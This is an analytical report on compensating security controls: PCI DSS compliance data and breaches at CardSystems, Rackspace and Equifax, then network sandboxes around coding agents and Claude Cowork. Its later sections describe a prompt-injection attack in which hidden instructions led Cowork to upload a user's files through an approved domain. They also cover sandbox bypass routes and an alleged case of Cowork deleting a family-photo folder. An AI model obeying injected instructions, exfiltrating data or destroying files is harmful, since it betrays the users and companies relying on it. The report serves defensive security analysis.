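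In the 2023 data, the three requirements for which organisations most often used substitutes (6, 8 and 11) also had the lowest rates of full compliance, at 52.4%, 57.1% and 47.6%. For Requirement 4, on encrypting card data in transit, nobody used a substitute and 90.5% of organisations were fully compliant. Requirements 6, 8 and 11 involve patching, password management and regular testing, which all demand constant work on many systems. Companies would both fall behind on this work and ask for exceptions to it even if every substitute worked perfectly, so the pattern doesn't show that substitutes break more often.

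Comparing breach rates between systems with substitute controls and systems with standard ones would also mislead unless the comparison accounted for other differences between the systems. Companies use substitutes where they have old software, difficult vendors or too few staff, and all three make a breach more likely regardless of how well the substitute works.

Breach investigations seem to offer stronger evidence. Verizon investigated nearly 300 thefts of payment-card data between 2010 and 2016, and its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that none of the organisations was fully compliant at the time. Chance cannot explain this, because about 20% of the companies that Verizon assessed in 2014 were fully compliant at the interim stage. If compliance made no difference, one would expect about 60 compliant victims among 300.

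Compliance may well protect companies, but the investigators who assessed the victims' compliance already knew how the attackers had got in, and an investigator who starts from a successful attack will usually find a control that was not working. Investigators could easily record an approved substitute that let an attacker through as an unmet requirement. The statistic would then include failures of substitute controls without identifying them as such.

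### CardSystems: certified, then found non-compliant

CardSystems Solutions, an American card-payment processor, went from certified to non-compliant in the same way. Merrick Bank refused to let CardSystems handle transactions until it had passed an audit under Visa's security programme (CISP), a forerunner of PCI DSS. Cable & Wireless Security, the auditor CardSystems chose and paid, concluded that the company operated in a way "consistent with industry best practices and the intent of Visa's CISP program". Visa approved CardSystems in June 2004. In May 2005 CardSystems discovered that hackers had broken in.

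Merrick's chairman told a House subcommittee in *Statement of David B. Watson* (Watson, 2005) that forensic investigators had found CardSystems had been keeping transaction data against the card brands' rules since 1998, including throughout the audit. They also found signs of unauthorised activity on its servers from April 2004, two months before Visa's approval. As many as 40 million accounts may have been exposed, although by July 2005 the investigators had confirmed the export of data on only about 263,000 cards.

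Merrick later sued Savvis, which had taken over the auditor's business, alleging a loss of $16 million in payments to the card brands (Navetta, *Merrick Bank v. Savvis*, 2009). The judge refused to dismiss the claim at an early stage (*Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al*, U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2010). The ruling took Merrick's allegations as true for the sake of argument and did not decide whether the audit was negligent.

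CardSystems would be an excellent case for studying substitute controls if the record showed that it had used one. Internet News' *CardSystems May Close Doors* reported that the audit had found no deficiencies "that were not covered by compensating controls". If that is right, the auditor found problems and accepted substitute controls for them. But neither the judge's account of Merrick's complaint nor Watson's testimony mentions a compensating control, and the audit reports went to the court under seal. Nobody can tell from the public record what the substitutes were or whether the attackers got past one of them. CardSystems therefore does not count here as a failed substitute and cannot be judged against any criterion.

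CardSystems' chief executive told Congress that the auditor had missed both the stored data and the lack of encryption. According to eWeek, Savvis answered that the systems it was told to look at were fine at the time. Both statements could be true, because an auditor who examines only the systems a client points out can approve them all and still miss problems elsewhere. A company that wants a reliable opinion of a substitute control has to let the assessor look for paths around it.

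### Rackspace: a server rule in place of a patch

The December 2022 breach at Rackspace Technology is much more clearly linked to a substitute control. Rackspace, a Texas cloud company, ran Microsoft's Exchange email software for nearly 30,000 customers. There is no public evidence that anyone filed its arrangement as a PCI compensating control, but it had the same parts: a required action, a reason for not taking it and another measure in its place.

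In late September 2022, Microsoft confirmed that attackers were exploiting two flaws in Exchange. It had no patch ready, so it recommended a rule that made a server reject requests resembling the known attack. Researchers soon found ways around the first version, and Microsoft revised the rule more than once in the following weeks. On November 8, it released a security update that fixed the flaws.

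Rackspace had applied the mitigation but held back the update because of reports that it caused authentication errors, which the company feared could take down its email servers. Twenty-four days after the update came out, on December 2, Rackspace found ransomware on its servers and shut off the email service. It never restored the service, instead moving customers to Microsoft's cloud. Rackspace attributed the attack to a criminal group called Play and said the group had accessed stored mail belonging to 27 customers.

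The attackers had used a third flaw in Exchange to reach one of the original two by a route that the blocking rule did not cover. The security company CrowdStrike, which investigated several intrusions by the same group, described the route publicly on December 20. The November update closed this route because it fixed all three flaws.

Rackspace argued that Microsoft had given it no reason to expect this. Microsoft had said the third flaw let an attacker gain extra privileges, but not that it could be combined with another flaw to run code on a server from outside. Rackspace also called the attack a "zero-day", a term for an attack on a flaw that has no patch yet.

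The first part of the defence is reasonable, because a customer has to rely on the vendor's description of a flaw and the combined attack was not public when the criminals used it against Rackspace. The "zero-day" label is harder to accept because the patch had been available for over three weeks. Microsoft had also rated the third flaw critical, so Rackspace could have known that the update fixed a serious problem the mitigation was never designed to address, even if it could not have known how an attacker would exploit it.

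The problem was that the same rule came to be used in place of more fixes than it had been at first. In September, no patch existed, and the mitigation had to protect against two known flaws. From November 8, it stood in for the whole update, which fixed other flaws too.

The mitigation failed the PCI criterion that a substitute must address the additional risk of not meeting the requirement. The risk of postponing an update includes every flaw the update fixes, not just the publicized ones, and Rackspace had no protection against at least one of them. The mitigation arguably also failed to provide a similar level of defence, but that diagnosis is less useful because the revised rule may have worked well enough against the original attack. A company can avoid this mistake by listing every flaw that a postponed update would have fixed and noting what protects against each one in the meantime.

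The constraint, fear of a faulty update, also deserves scrutiny. A faulty update is a real danger to an email service with 30,000 customers, and companies that install every patch on the first day sometimes regret it. But a company can test for faults by installing the update on a few servers and watching what happens. The fear should weaken each week as the vendor and other customers report their experience. Rackspace was weighing the risk of an outage against the risk of a breach, and its email service went down permanently.

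Limiting who could reach the vulnerable system would have worked better than the rule Rackspace relied on, which blocked only one form of attack. The PCI standard gives such a limit as its example of a good substitute for a missing patch, and it protects even against attacks that nobody has described yet. CrowdStrike similarly advised companies that could not install the update to turn off web access to Exchange until they could. That would have annoyed a lot of Rackspace's customers, because many people read their email in a browser. The rule was attractive partly because it did not inconvenience users.

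Complying with PCI DSS would not have protected Rackspace either. The standard allows a month for installing critical patches, so a payment company in the same position on December 2 would still have been within the deadline and would not yet have needed a compensating control.

### Equifax: an inspection device that had stopped inspecting

At Equifax, one of the three large American credit-reporting companies, a control had stopped working and nobody noticed for a long time; the problem was not a gap in what it covered. The control was a network device that monitored traffic from outside the application. Equifax had not recorded it as a substitute, but it is the kind of control companies turn to when they cannot enforce a rule closer to the source.

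The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee both reported on the Equifax breach in 2018, and they agree on the main events. In March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in widely used web software. Equifax passed the warning on to its staff, but the people responsible for the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit files did not patch it. A scan then failed to find the flaw. In May attackers got in through that website, found login details for other databases and spent about eleven weeks running some 9,000 queries. They took personal data on about 148 million people.

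Equifax had a device that decrypted network traffic so that other security tools could examine it. This setup should have detected the data leaving. To decrypt traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that proves a system's identity and expires on a set date. The certificate had expired, so the device kept passing traffic without decrypting it, and the other tools could not read it.

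By either inquiry's account, the device had stopped inspecting traffic well before the attackers arrived, but the inquiries differ on how long it was out of action. GAO reported that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House committee's staff reported that the device had been inactive for 19 months. Different end points may explain part of the gap. If GAO's 10 months run up to the start of the theft in May 2017, the device had been out of action for a little over a year when Equifax fixed it at the end of July. If the House figure runs up to the fix, the two accounts are still more than six months apart. This is odd, since a certificate carries its own expiry date, and the inquiries may have examined different certificates.

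Equifax staff noticed suspicious traffic almost immediately after they installed a new certificate on July 29, 2017, and they took the website offline the next day. This quick detection is the best evidence that the control would have mattered. A working device would probably have made the eleven weeks of theft much shorter, though it would not have kept the attackers out, because it only made traffic visible.

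If Equifax had filed the device as a compensating control, it would have failed the last PCI criterion, that a substitute must address the requirement now and in the future. The design was sound, and an assessor who tested the device in 2015 might have passed it with good reason. But Equifax did not do the upkeep that the standard expects between assessments. The House staff found that the company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important web domains, so this was a failure of management rather than one overlooked certificate.

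### Why a network control can fail without anyone noticing

A failed inspection device is usually harder to notice than a broken door lock, because nobody depends on its output from hour to hour. While the Equifax device was not inspecting traffic, consumers could still reach the website and staff could still do their work. The only sign of trouble was a lack of alerts, which would also occur if nobody were attacking the network.

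A control's effectiveness depends heavily on what happens when it stops working. The Equifax device failed open, so traffic continued without inspection after its certificate expired. Had it failed closed, traffic would have stopped and taken the dispute website down, and someone would have renewed the certificate the same day.

Companies have an understandable reason to prefer controls that fail open, since an expired certificate should not cut consumers off from a service they may urgently need. For a device that only monitors traffic, failing open may be the right choice, provided that something else raises an alarm. Failing open is much harder to defend in a substitute control, because the company has already given up the original control and has nothing behind the substitute. The software policy check in Shaw's experiment also failed open, letting through requests that arrived without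 a destination.

The Equifax device was installed, switched on and connected in the right place, so reading its configuration might not have revealed the problem, but sending harmless test traffic through it probably would have. A company can send such traffic automatically every day, and the effort is small compared with the harm a failure can do if it goes unnoticed for a year. The company can also set an alarm so that someone investigates when a device that normally inspects thousands of connections an hour reports none.

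Yearly assessments are too infrequent for this kind of failure. The device was out of action long enough to span at least one annual assessment by the House staff's count, and almost long enough by GAO's. An assessor who sampled other systems that year, or who accepted a diagram showing the device in place, would have missed the failure.

Verizon's data suggest that companies are weakest at regularly testing their systems and networks. Requirement 11, which covers this testing, had the lowest rate of full compliance in every year from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, only 47.6% of organisations fully complied with it, and Verizon found 9.1% of the requirement's controls missing, the largest gap for any requirement.

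## Network limits on coding agents: how they work and what they cover

The Equifax device only made traffic visible, whereas the network filters that companies put around coding agents can also block it. A coding agent writes, runs and tests software, mostly by running commands in a shell, a text interface for starting other programs. It can therefore start almost any program on the machine. A company cannot list every program that might send customer records out of its network, so it limits where traffic can go.

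### One request, from the shell to the network

Suppose a script started by the agent tries to upload a customer spreadsheet to an outside file-sharing site over an encrypted connection. GitHub Next, the research arm of the code-hosting company GitHub, documents a filter that would handle this request in its *Security Architecture*. It built the filter for agents that run in automated software pipelines. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that shares the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A proxy, which forwards other programs' traffic, runs in a separate container.

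The script must first send the site's name to a name server to get the site's numeric address. This lookup reveals which site the script is trying to reach, but not whether it will fetch or send data. The lookup is also a message that leaves the machine, so the filter lets the agent query only a few trusted name servers, by default Google's. The filter checks the site's name later.

The script then opens a connection to the address it received. Kernel rules redirect the connection to the proxy, whatever the script's settings are. At this level the filter can read the address and the port, a number that usually indicates the type of service. The address does not reliably identify the site, because many sites can share one address.

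The proxy therefore has to get the name again, this time from the opening message of the encrypted connection, where it is normally readable. The proxy cannot read the page requested, the method (whether the request fetches or sends) or the spreadsheet. It could have read all of these if the script had used an unencrypted connection.

Some proxies decrypt traffic by ending the encrypted connection themselves, reading the request and opening a new connection to the site. A filter could then search the upload for customer records. But every program behind such a proxy has to trust the proxy's certificate, and some security-sensitive programs accept only the certificate they expect. GitHub Next decided against decryption for this reason. Anthropic also leaves it off by default in Claude Code's sandbox, but warns that the proxy then relies on the site name that the requesting program supplies.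 The company recommends a decrypting proxy for organizations that need a stronger guarantee.

The proxy then compares the name with the allowlist. The file-sharing site is not on the list, so the script gets an error and the spreadsheet stays where it is. Nobody had to identify the site as dangerous beforehand. Further rules on the host drop any traffic not going to the proxy or a trusted name server. This includes traffic over protocols the proxy does not handle, such as SSH, which developers use to log in to other machines.

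An allowed hostname can still resolve to an unexpected address, so some products check both. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, blocks hostnames that resolve to private network addresses or whose lookup fails. Claude Code blocks hostnames that resolve only to the machine itself or to a few other local addresses, but it allows approved intranet sites. Its earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed hostname resolved to.

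Finally, the proxy logs the attempt with its time, source and destination. An investigator cannot tell from this record why the script tried to connect. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes fuller logging in Agentic Workflows, a GitHub product for running agents in pipelines. The firewall logs destinations, a separate proxy logs requests to the AI model, and a gateway logs tool calls, so an investigator can reconstruct what led to a connection. OpenAI similarly combines records on its own staff's machines. When security software flags something odd, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs, including the user's request and any network block, and the security team reviews its analysis.

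GitHub Next designed its filter to fail closed. If the proxy crashes, connections time out, and if the redirection rules don't load, the host's rules drop the traffic. This protection fails if an attacker gains full control of the host and deletes its rules. GitHub Next accepts that risk because such an attacker could already read the secrets on the machine.

### Settings that programs can ignore

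OpenAI's first network limit for Codex on Windows had no means of enforcement. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that OpenAI did not want to ask users for administrator rights, so it could not use firewall rules. Instead, Codex set environment variables for each command, which are named values that a program can read when it runs. Some directed web traffic to a proxy address where nothing was listening. Others made the remote connections of Git, a tool for tracking and sharing code, fail immediately.

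This stopped many ordinary tools, because they follow such variables. But Wiesen calls the protection "only advisory", since a program with its own networking code may never read the variables. A harmless program could bypass the limit by accident, so the limit could not stop a hostile one.

Windows Firewall can block a program or a user, but neither option worked for Codex at first. A rule against Codex would not have covered the Git or Python processes it starts, and a rule against Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs. A rule against the user would have blocked all of the developer's network access. OpenAI therefore created a separate Windows account for the agent's offline commands and blocked all outbound traffic from that account. This required a one-time request for administrator rights and a more complicated setup, partly because the new account also needed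 permission to read the developer's files.

Claude Code uses similar proxy variables but does not rely on programs to obey them. On Linux, the kernel gives each sandboxed command a private network environment with no connection to the real network, so the proxy is the only way out. The variables tell programs where the proxy is, and a program that ignores them cannot connect to anything, even a site on the allowlist. In OpenAI's first version, such a program would have reached the internet. Anyone assessing such a setting can therefore ask what happens when a program ignores it.

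Containers and the sandboxing tools that Claude Code uses on macOS and Linux share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is separated from the host by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, recommends virtual machines for this reason and says their overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the model.

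A firewall elsewhere on the network is even harder for the agent to tamper with, and it would keep working if something took over the agent's whole machine. But it usually cannot identify which process sent the traffic, so it has to apply the same rules to the agent and the developer unless they use separate machines or addresses.

### Every process the agent can start

A filter has to cover every process that could send the customer records, because a single uncovered process could leak them. Processes that a shell command starts, directly or through a script, are the easiest to cover because child processes inherit operating-system limits.

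Tool servers, hooks and setup steps start outside the agent's shell, and any of them may have full network access while the shell has none. Tool servers are separate programs that many agents use to reach something like a database through the Model Context Protocol. The agent's application usually starts the local ones, and remote ones run on somebody else's machine. Hooks are commands that the application runs automatically at certain moments, such as before each tool call. Setup steps install software before the agent begins work.

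Containers that the agent starts itself were the hardest problem for GitHub Next. Its filter wraps the command that creates them, so each new container joins the filtered network. The host's rules are a backup in case the wrapper has a bug.

Network limits also may not cover code that runs later. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that a sandboxed command may write a script or start-up file that another program, or the developer, then runs outside the sandbox. Codex and Claude Code both protect their own configuration files against such writes. They cannot protect every file this way, because coding agents need to write scripts, and developers will run some of them in an ordinary terminal.

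### NVIDIA's case for operating-system controls

NVIDIA's red team argues that checks in the agent's application are insufficient for an agent that writes and runs code, because the application cannot observe or control the processes that the agent's commands start. Controls in the operating system cover those processes too.

The team considers three controls mandatory:

- **Network egress:** block connections to arbitrary sites, so that an attacker cannot take data out or control the machine remotely.
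- **Files outside the workspace:** block writes to them, because the system may run some of these files automatically.
- **Configuration files:** block writes to the agent's own configuration wherever it is, because hooks and tool servers often run outside the sandbox. The agent should not be able to change these files even with the user's approval.

It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, sandboxing the whole development environment, including its hooks and tool servers, and regularly rebuilding the sandbox. The team wants companies to give an agent only the credentials its current task needs.

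NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports the results of a team's attacks on several agents over six months. Instructions to the model and reviews by a second model routinely failed. Strict egress controls forced the team to work entirely through the agent, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. The team still obtained credentials by persuading agents to reveal them in the chat.

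An egress filter does not inspect an agent's replies to the people who talk to it. A company's agent that answers questions from outsiders could disclose a customer record even while every network rule works as intended. NVIDIA's list of controls therefore starts with limiting who can talk to the agent, ahead of sandboxing and egress filtering.

The post doesn't say how many agents were tested or how many attacks succeeded, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is NVIDIA's own. It therefore supports the view that egress limits hinder attackers, but doesn't show by how much. The argument about processes is stronger because it follows from how operating systems work. But the operating system can only confine a command if the application starts it inside the sandbox, and three widely used products do this to differing extents.

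### GitHub Copilot's firewall

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on code in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, the company's automation service. According to GitHub, a firewall limits the agent's internet access by default. The firewall always allows the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub. A recommended allowlist, also on by default, adds common sources of software packages and containers, certificate authorities, and sites that supply web browsers for testing.

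A company can add whole domains, including subdomains, or only a particular path on a site. A path rule is much narrower, but it works on encrypted traffic only if the firewall can decrypt the request.

The firewall covers processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool (Bash is a common shell). It does not cover tool servers or the setup steps that a company configures, and it works only in the GitHub Actions environment. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it and advises against treating it as a comprehensive security solution. For the customer-records rule, the gap is serious if the agent reads the records through a tool server, because the firewall does not limit where that server can connect.

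GitHub has applied limits to tool servers elsewhere. In Agentic Workflows, a gateway in a separate container starts the servers and holds their credentials, and the agent can use the servers only through the gateway. GitHub Next's filter also covers tool servers that run beside the agent.

When the Copilot firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request, the proposed code change that a developer reviews. The warning includes the blocked address and the command that made the request. The pull request is a good place for this warning because the reviewer knows what the task was and can judge whether the connection made sense.

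Since April 2026, administrators have been able to control the firewall across an organisation (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). By default, though, each repository (a project's store of code) can turn the firewall off or add its own destinations. A company that relies on the firewall as a substitute control would have to lock both settings.

### OpenAI Codex's internet settings

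Codex runs either in OpenAI's cloud or on the user's own machine. In the cloud, setup scripts run before the agent starts. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says these scripts have full internet access so that they can install software, and the agent then works offline unless the company changes the setting. Codex also removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts. Under the default settings, the agent therefore never has both internet access and those secrets, but the setup scripts have both and may run code that other people wrote.

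A company that turns internet access on can start with an empty allowlist, use a preset list of about 70 domains or allow everything. It can also restrict the agent to the three request methods meant for retrieving information, which blocks ordinary uploads. This helps because the preset list includes large services such as GitHub and Google. Anthropic warns in its documentation that approving a domain as broad as GitHub's can let data leak, which later happened through an approved domain in Claude Cowork. The restriction reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because even a request to retrieve a page sends some information to the site.

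When Codex runs on the user's machine, its network access is off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a separate feature, the network proxy, enforces the domain list and is also off by default. With network access on and the proxy off, commands can connect anywhere, so a developer who enables the network for one download can allow much more than intended. If the proxy is on and the list is empty, all connections are blocked.

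These local limits apply to sandboxed commands and the programs they start. Tool servers, app connectors, browser control and actions a user has approved outside the sandbox have their own controls. Web search also has its own controls, and by default it uses OpenAI's stored index of pages instead of visiting live sites. OpenAI cautions that a domain rule does not show whether an allowed site is trustworthy.

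If the operating system cannot enforce the chosen limits, Codex does not run the command. On Windows, it can fall back to a sandbox with weaker network isolation, but it still rejects policies that this sandbox cannot support.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, its list of allowed domains starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. The user can allow the domain for the session or permanently. A company can instead choose a strict allowlist, which blocks unlisted domains without asking the user.

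The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do tool servers, hooks and helper programs. The web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, so limiting the sandbox to one domain doesn't stop that tool from reaching others. Anthropic advises anyone who wants a single boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its standalone sandbox software.

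Some shell commands can run outside the sandbox. Users can exempt tools that do not work in it, and Anthropic suggests this for several common developer tools in its troubleshooting advice. An exempt command has the user's full access. Claude can also ask to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, although a company can disable this. These exceptions are practical, but they mean the sandbox covers less than an assessor might assume from seeing it switched on.

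The user's choice of permission mode can weaken the network limit too. In the widely used mode that skips permission prompts, sandboxed commands can reach unlisted sites unless the company has set a strict or centrally managed allowlist. In auto mode, Claude proposes extra sites for an individual command and the classifier decides whether to allow them. A company that adopted the network limit because it did not trust a model to follow the customer-records rule is then letting a model relax that limit, unless it has set one of those allowlists.

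If a machine lacks a component the sandbox needs to start, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Anthropic provides a setting that makes Claude Code exit instead. A company that relies on the sandbox as a substitute control needs that setting, because otherwise a missing software package could leave some machines without the control.

Even a correctly configured limit needs testing. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in early versions of the software underlying Claude Code's sandbox. The software did not properly enforce the network limit when the policy allowed no domains, which should have been the strictest setting. Test traffic could have exposed the bug, as with Equifax's device. Anthropic has fixed it.

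The test also has to run the same way the agent's commands do. Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands, because a command that the user types into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, where it would not test the agent's limits.

| | Copilot cloud agent | Codex in the cloud | Codex on the user's machine | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Firewall and recommended allowlist on | Internet on during setup, off for the agent | Network off | Sandbox off; no domains pre-approved once it is on |
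| What a company can allow | Domains or paths on a site | Domains, with an optional limit on request methods | Domains, if the network proxy is on | Domains, addresses and ports |
| What the limit covers | Processes started through the agent's Bash tool | The agent phase | Sandboxed commands and their child processes | Sandboxed shell commands and their child processes |
| What it does not cover | Tool servers, setup steps, processes outside GitHub Actions | Setup scripts | Tool servers, app connectors, browser control, approved exceptions | File and web tools, tool servers, hooks, exempt commands |

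Codex has more restrictive defaults, but the best product for the customer-records rule depends on how the agent gets the records. If the agent reads them from files through the shell, all three products can limit where the shell sends them. If it uses a tool server, the company needs another control around that server with any of the three products, unless the company puts the server inside a wider boundary.

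### How an outer boundary reduces the need for approval

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The sandbox let the agent read files, write inside its workspace and run commands there largely without interruption, but denied it network access by default.

A permission prompt requires the user to predict what a command will do, which can be difficult with a long script. A boundary limits what the command can do, so the user doesn't have to predict the harms it prevents. If sandboxed commands cannot reach an outside site, nobody has to check each of them for a hidden upload. The user has to make a decision only when a command needs to cross the boundary, for example to connect to a new site. OpenAI likewise lets Codex continue without confirmation inside its limits and requires approval to go beyond them.

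The 84% figure measures interruptions, not security. Fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue, but the figure does not show that users judge the remaining ones more carefully. Those prompts matter most, since a single wrong approval can open the boundary. NVIDIA therefore wants a new approval every time an action would cross it, and considers one approval for repeated use inadequate. Claude Code's option to approve a site for a whole session is more convenient, but it leaves the site open to later commands that the user has not seen.

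Relaxing approval makes sense only for harms that the boundary prevents. A command can delete the project's files without leaving the workspace, so a network limit is no reason to stop checking for such commands. Calls to a tool server outside the sandbox also still need checking, however strict the shell's limits are. Codex always asks for approval when a tool on such a server is labelled as destructive, but this safeguard works only if the tool's maker labelled it correctly.

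## Claude Cowork: data sent out through an approved domain

Claude Code's permission prompts are designed for users who can read a shell command. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview in January 2026, shares Claude Code's foundations but is meant for people most of whom can't read one. It does office work such as sorting folders, filling in spreadsheets and drafting reports. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web*, more than 90% of its use by July 2026 was not software development.

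### A boundary for people who cannot read shell commands

Anthropic argues that the boundary should be "absolute and always-on" if approving an exception takes expertise that the typical user lacks. It gives the example of a one-line command that finds and deletes every temporary file in a folder, which a developer can check at a glance but an accountant shouldn't have to check.

The two groups may be more alike than this suggests, since most testers in Anthropic's coding study let a clearly dangerous command through. So the argument for a fixed boundary also applies to many developers, although they would tolerate less friction from it.

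The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent in a virtual machine (VM) on the user's computer, using the virtualisation software that comes with macOS and Windows. The VM could access only two folders on the host, the one the user had chosen to work in and a settings folder. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. The VM received a token with limited powers for that session, which could be revoked without affecting the user's own login. An egress allowlist limited the domains to which the VM could send traffic.

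Nothing in this design could authorize an exception, whereas in Claude Code a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

Once an employee connects a folder of customer records to Cowork, the agent can access those records. The customer-records rule then depends heavily on the allowlist.

### How a permitted destination carried files to an outsider

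Cowork cannot run without contacting Anthropic's service, so that address had to be on the list of approved domains. But other Anthropic customers can store files at the same address, and the service puts each upload in whichever account the request's credentials belong to. An outsider with an account could therefore receive a file without the agent contacting an unlisted site.

PromptArmor, an AI security company, demonstrated this in the week of Cowork's release. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload other files from the user's folder to an account standing in for an attacker's. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list of approved domains.

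Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, called the attack "a creative workaround", but Anthropic already knew about the weakness it used. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the weakness had come to light in Claude Code in October 2025. PromptArmor said that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

At that point Anthropic was relying partly on its users. It advised them to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor objected that nobody should expect non-technical users to recognise such actions. The objection is strong because Anthropic had built the VM for people who could not judge what the agent was doing. The advice about files was easier to follow, but it fitted poorly with Anthropic's promotion of Cowork for organising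 people's desktops.

Anthropic later wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly", and an ordinary test would have supported that statement. A tester who tried to reach an unlisted site would have seen the filter block the connection and might have judged the control adequate. To find the flaw, the tester would have had to try sending a file to an outsider through each allowed site.

### An allowlist entry as a grant of functions

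Anthropic now thinks of each entry on the allowlist as a "capability grant", which lets the agent use every function reachable at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Suppose a company adds its file-storage provider to the list so that the agent can download templates. The agent can now also upload files there, and perhaps share them with strangers or send email notifications. Whoever approves the entry has to consider everything the agent could do through the provider's service, and in whose accounts.

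The agent can also reach a site that is not on the list if a permitted service will fetch pages from it on request. The filter then records only a connection to the permitted service.

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes much narrower permissions. An agent would start out unable to send data anywhere. For each task, a trusted authority would issue a revocable permission that names the destination, the type of data and the purpose of the transfer. Cowork's permission might have covered sending the conversation to Anthropic to get the model's reply, but not storing files in a stranger's account. A network filter cannot enforce the purpose, but it can check which account a request uses if it can decrypt the request.

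Checking the account also removes the need to recognise confidential data. *The Framing Gap* (2026), which studies data theft through prompt injection, argues that a filter that reads content will fail against an attacker who encodes the secret. It favours checking the destination or the provenance (where something came from), and holds that a destination allowlist leaves the attacker nothing to vary. Cowork shows that this is true only if no outsider can receive data at any listed destination. Outsiders could receive data through Anthropic's service, so the repair had to use provenance.

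### The repair and where it had to sit

Anthropic added a proxy inside the VM that intercepts traffic to its service. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that VM. If injected instructions supply an outsider's credentials, the proxy rejects the request even though the address is permitted. It also blocks request settings that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

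The check works inside the VM because every request there comes from one known session, so it can recognize credentials that don't belong to that session. It would not have worked on Anthropic's servers alone, where a Cowork request looks the same as a request from any other customer's software, and an upload with the attacker's valid credentials looks like a customer saving a file.

Anthropic's statement that "only the VM knows provenance" is slightly too strong, because a company's own network also has some information about where a request came from. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a feature for business customers that uses this information. The customer's proxy adds a label to each request, naming the organisations whose accounts people on that network may use, and Anthropic's servers refuse requests from any other account. The proxy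 has to decrypt the traffic to add the label, and it should overwrite any existing label so that a program can't supply its own.

This check is coarser than the one in the VM, because it treats everyone on the network alike and doesn't cover a laptop that connects from home without the company's proxy. But it runs outside the VM, so it is a useful second barrier for a company that relies on the allowlist.

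The token check protects only Anthropic's own address. Data can still be sent out through any other approved service where an outsider can open an account, because those services don't use Anthropic's token.

The proxy's position inside the VM is also a weakness, because the proxy presumably would not survive an attacker taking full control of the VM. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive this because they operate outside the VM's kernel.

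Software on the host computer could also remove the network limits. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin found a way for software already running on a Windows computer to take over Cowork's VM and remove its limits. Anthropic does not regard this as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. That position is fair with respect to the user's files, which such an attacker could usually steal directly. It is less reassuring to a company that relies on security software to detect the theft, because that software cannot inspect the VM.

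According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, though existing desktop deployments keep the local VM. All traffic from a cloud session goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the sandbox cannot reconfigure. Because Anthropic runs both the proxy and the sandbox, it should be able to tell which session a request came from without putting the check next to the agent's code. The drawback is that Anthropic's servers process any local files the agent opens.

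### What isolation hid from the customer

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs, files and connections for signs of an attack. EDR software on the host detects Cowork's VM only as a single process and can't read its contents, because the isolation that confines the agent also blocks the company's monitoring.

In May 2026 Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admitted was not the same as live monitoring. Live monitoring may let a security team stop an upload partway through, whereas a log read later can only help the team work out what was taken. Even that may be difficult because, as Anthropic notes, the log shows only a successful, authorised request when injected text has made an agent send data out. A theft through the approved domain could easily have looked like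 normal use.

Customers can now retrieve records of Cowork activity through the Compliance API. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, which describes the earlier local design, said that neither this API nor audit logs captured that activity. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* also describes a real-time stream of events, including tool calls, connected folders and approval decisions. All events that follow from one prompt share an identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent did.

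But Cowork sends no events until an administrator sets up a destination. By default, the events leave out prompts, replies and the details of tool calls. A security team would learn that a tool ran successfully in a session with a certain folder attached, but not which file it opened. Administrators can turn on fuller records for most sessions started from the desktop app, but not for sessions started on the web or a phone.

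The stream also comes from the product the company is trying to monitor. EDR software would provide independent evidence, but it still cannot inspect the local VM or a cloud session.

### What the boundary does not cover

An agent that edits files can ruin them without sending any data out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records a February 2026 allegation by Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist. He had asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. He said it deleted a folder holding about 15 years of family photos, which he later recovered with help from Apple. If his account is right, the agent did all the damage inside a folder it had permission to use.

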